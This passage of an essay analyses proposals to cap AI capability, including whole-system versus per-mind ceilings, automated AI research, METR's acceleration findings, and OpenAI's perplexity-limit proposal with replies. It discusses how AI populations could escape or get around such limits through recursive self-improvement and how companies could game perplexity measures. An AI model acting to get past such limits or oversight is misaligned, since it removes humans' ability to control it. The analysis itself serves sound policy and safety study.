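A whole-system ceiling is much stricter. One copy from the example population does about 44 work-years a year, so a single copy would exceed a ceiling set at what one expert can do. A ceiling set at the level of a 50,000-expert organisation would allow the labour of only about 1,140 of the million copies. Even those would have to run more slowly, since no human organisation can finish ten years of serial work in twelve weeks.

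It is unclear how anyone would apply such a ceiling to existing AI. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 7 million digital workers in October 2025, about three times as many people as Walmart employs. Most of these instances work separately for different customers, so they are not one cooperating system, but they might become one. A regulator enforcing the ceiling would have to judge in advance whether instances could cooperate, which is the question premise 4 raises.

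If a whole-system ceiling did hold, the AIs could not outproduce or outthink humanity, and the risk argument would need some other source of power. The most plausible one is the position people give them. Dictators with ordinary human abilities have taken over countries because soldiers and officials obeyed them. An AI that ran a country's weapons and power supply might not need superhuman ability either. Some kinds of destruction also require little labour. For example, a small team with the right training might be able to make a dangerous pathogen, but this supports a claim about serious damage more than one about permanent loss of control. The argument would depend mostly on what people chose to hand over to AIs, and much of it would apply equally to untrustworthy human staff.

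### Whether a per-mind ceiling would last

A population of AIs that starts under a limit on each mind's intelligence might not stay under it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes what an intellect can do itself, its direct reach, from what it can eventually do with the help of anything it builds, its indirect reach. Speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ in direct reach. A fast mind is best at long chains of steps, and a collective is best at work that can be split into parts. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence would be, in some vague sense, the most capable, because it could solve problems beyond the direct reach of the other two.

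Speed, collective and quality superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could in time create the others. A speed superintelligence could use its extra time to design a better mind, and a collective could set up a department to do so. Humanity has this indirect reach too, if it can eventually build a superintelligence, but Bostrom expects any of the three forms to produce the other two faster than people could produce the first superintelligence.

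*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies to illustrate how much automating AI research could speed up AI progress. All three have the same total computing power for research, but they differ in time, staff and talent.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
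| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Talent | The median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | Everyone at the level of the world's best |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose AI researchers do fifty years of thinking in one calendar year. None of them is better than the best humans, so a limit on how intelligent each AI can be would allow the whole company.

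Most people would expect SlowCorp to make much less progress than NormalCorp, despite having the same computing power. If they are right, labour and time matter a great deal to AI research, and AutomatedCorp should make much more progress than NormalCorp. Anyone who accepts that SlowCorp would fall far behind but denies that AutomatedCorp would pull far ahead has to explain why extra labour stops helping at roughly the amount companies happen to have now.

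Cutting labour could cause severe losses even if adding it brought only modest gains. SlowCorp might do badly because a week is too short to run an experiment, learn from it and plan the next one. AutomatedCorp's staff do 2,500 times as many work-years as NormalCorp's, so each work-year comes with only 1/2,500 as much computing power for experiments. They could end up refining ideas that they could not test.

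The researchers Forethought interviewed had similar doubts, and expected a 900-fold increase in labour to speed up AI progress by only 2 to 20 times. Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once might lower the gain further. But if nothing else held AI back, even a twofold speed-up would halve the time a per-mind ceiling lasted.

### What has happened at Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and published a report in November 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop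 the acceleration from continuing.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. Salvaggio is more cautious about the report itself, pointing out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned it and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

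A doubling in research speed also doesn't show how close a bottleneck is. By Amdahl's formula, research could run twice as fast even if waiting for experiments had originally taken up almost half the time, but then there would be hardly anything left to gain. If waiting had taken up only 5% of the time, research could eventually run at up to 20 times its original speed.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

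The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that self-improving AI is unlikely to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people in a short time. That outcome requires growth to keep accelerating. In one model from Bostrom's book, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, but it has risen a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity about three days later. Thorstad compares such projections with a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

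Thorstad expects AI research to slow for a similar reason, and compares looking for ideas to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because the industry put in vastly more people and money. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not avoid this slowdown, because the problems themselves get harder.

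Thorstad also cites bottlenecks as a reason for doubt. Any part of an algorithm that researchers can't speed up limits how much faster the whole algorithm can run, as in Amdahl's law, and this applies to each round of self-improvement.

The history of chips gives some support to both sides. If their capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold while research productivity was falling. Chips could keep improving despite that fall as long as research effort kept growing, and AI could supply more effort. The example population does about 11,000 times as much work as a company with 4,000 researchers. After an eighteenfold fall in productivity, it would still have about 600 times the company's output if output depended only on labour. However, chip makers could buy more equipment as they hired more people, while an AI population might have to wait years for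 new data centres.

Thorstad's case is also stronger against quality superintelligence than against AI that only slightly exceeds the best humans. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and concedes that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The claim that no single mind can exceed the best humans fails as soon as one AI clearly does, which might take only a small advance. In mathematics, it may already have failed with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Quality superintelligence would take far more improvement, because it requires a gap like the one between humans and other animals.

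### Earlier proposals to limit AI

If AI researchers can push past a ceiling on the intelligence of each mind, the ceiling will last only if people enforce it. One early proposal, from Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy's 2018 paper *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, was to limit an AI's computing power and memory and deliberately make it worse at some tasks, so that its abilities would not exceed human ones by orders of magnitude.

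A limit on a machine's computing power restricts how fast an AI can run on it and how many copies it can host. But a million machines that are each within the limit could still host a million cooperating copies. Better software would also let the same machine do more each year, so a limit that held AI to human level when it came into force could be too loose a few years later.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

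"All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. If it means each person, a single copy from the example population is not superintelligent in the quality of its work, because the best experts do equally good work. It would finish ten times sooner, which might count as outperforming them. If it means everyone together, a single copy falls far short of superintelligence, but the whole population might qualify at work that can easily be divided.

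A company could comply with the ban by training a model no better than the best experts. It could then create the example population by buying more chips and running more copies, which the ban wouldn't cover because it applies only to development.

### OpenAI's call for limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed people. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" in a statement that Landymore (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, uses the phrase "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The two phrases differ in meaning because a million copies of a model are much more capable than one copy but no smarter.

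Constantin (2026) explains the proposal's two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company should show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one. Neither principle specifies whether speed or the number of copies counts towards a limit. OpenAI has also left open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it and what would happen if a company didn't.

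OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which could indirectly bring in speed and the number of copies. People might be able to monitor a hundred copies of a model but not a million, especially if each worked ten times faster than its human inspectors. Testing one copy at a time would not show whether people could monitor all of them at once.

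Limits that rise with human abilities are also harder to interpret. AI assistants increase what people can do, so better AI could itself justify a higher limit. Genewein and colleagues avoided a similar problem by comparing AI with experts who have only 2010 technology.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards a limit with perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had argued for it a week earlier.

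Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage it has not seen in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If the passage has *n* tokens and these probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

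Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. If that is right, perplexity tracks something more basic than scores on particular tests. OpenAI's perplexity scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that the models gained new skills as their scores improved, from fluent conversation to results on open mathematical problems. The scores are logarithms, and if they are natural logarithms per token, the models' uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.2.

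Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The test uses text from OpenAI's own code, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how the company measured it.

Running a model faster or making more copies of it doesn't change its perplexity. A model run ten times faster would assign the same probability to every token, and so would each of a million copies, because they all use the same weights. The example population therefore has the same perplexity as a single copy running at human speed, and a limit on perplexity would apply equally to both.

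Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of a single mind. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can greatly improve its reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress.

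In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow AI progress, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year. This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a perplexity limit would at most halve the rate of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

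Perplexity is also not much use for comparing AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at the task than even small models of the time, which were plainly less intelligent than people in most other ways. A perplexity limit set at human level would rule out nearly all of today's AI and much of what came before it. Companies would have to choose some lower perplexity and find out by other means what models at that level could do.

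### Kaplan's reply and limits on use

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and praises loss as a research tool, but sees problems with basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so the limit would give companies a reason to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

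These objections concern how good a single model can become. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges, and they concern the same thing: perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. None is about a company running more copies of a permitted model or running them faster. Pachocki does want limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which could include the number of copies or their speed.

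Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and would prefer to combine it with limits on improvements in training methods.

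They worry more that AI could get around the limit indirectly. They find it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter AIs despite the limit. Kaplan shares this concern and writes that people must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, without human oversight. A population of AIs doing AI research could start this process even if none of them were superhuman, so a limit would have to cover what AIs do as well as how well each one thinks.

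Some of Anthropic's proposals come closer to this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. The figures on computing power are directly relevant to speed and numbers, because the computing power available for research limits how many copies can work on it and how fast. But these are measurements, and companies would still have to agree on limits. Larsen and colleagues mention the option of making companies move computing power away from improving their models, which would leave less for AIs doing research, however clever each one was.

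Landymore reports that Amodei has chosen to have Anthropic wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The example population could do about 1.7 million work-years of research in that time, so even a short wait delays a great deal of labour. But the policy doesn't limit how many copies can start work once the wait ends.
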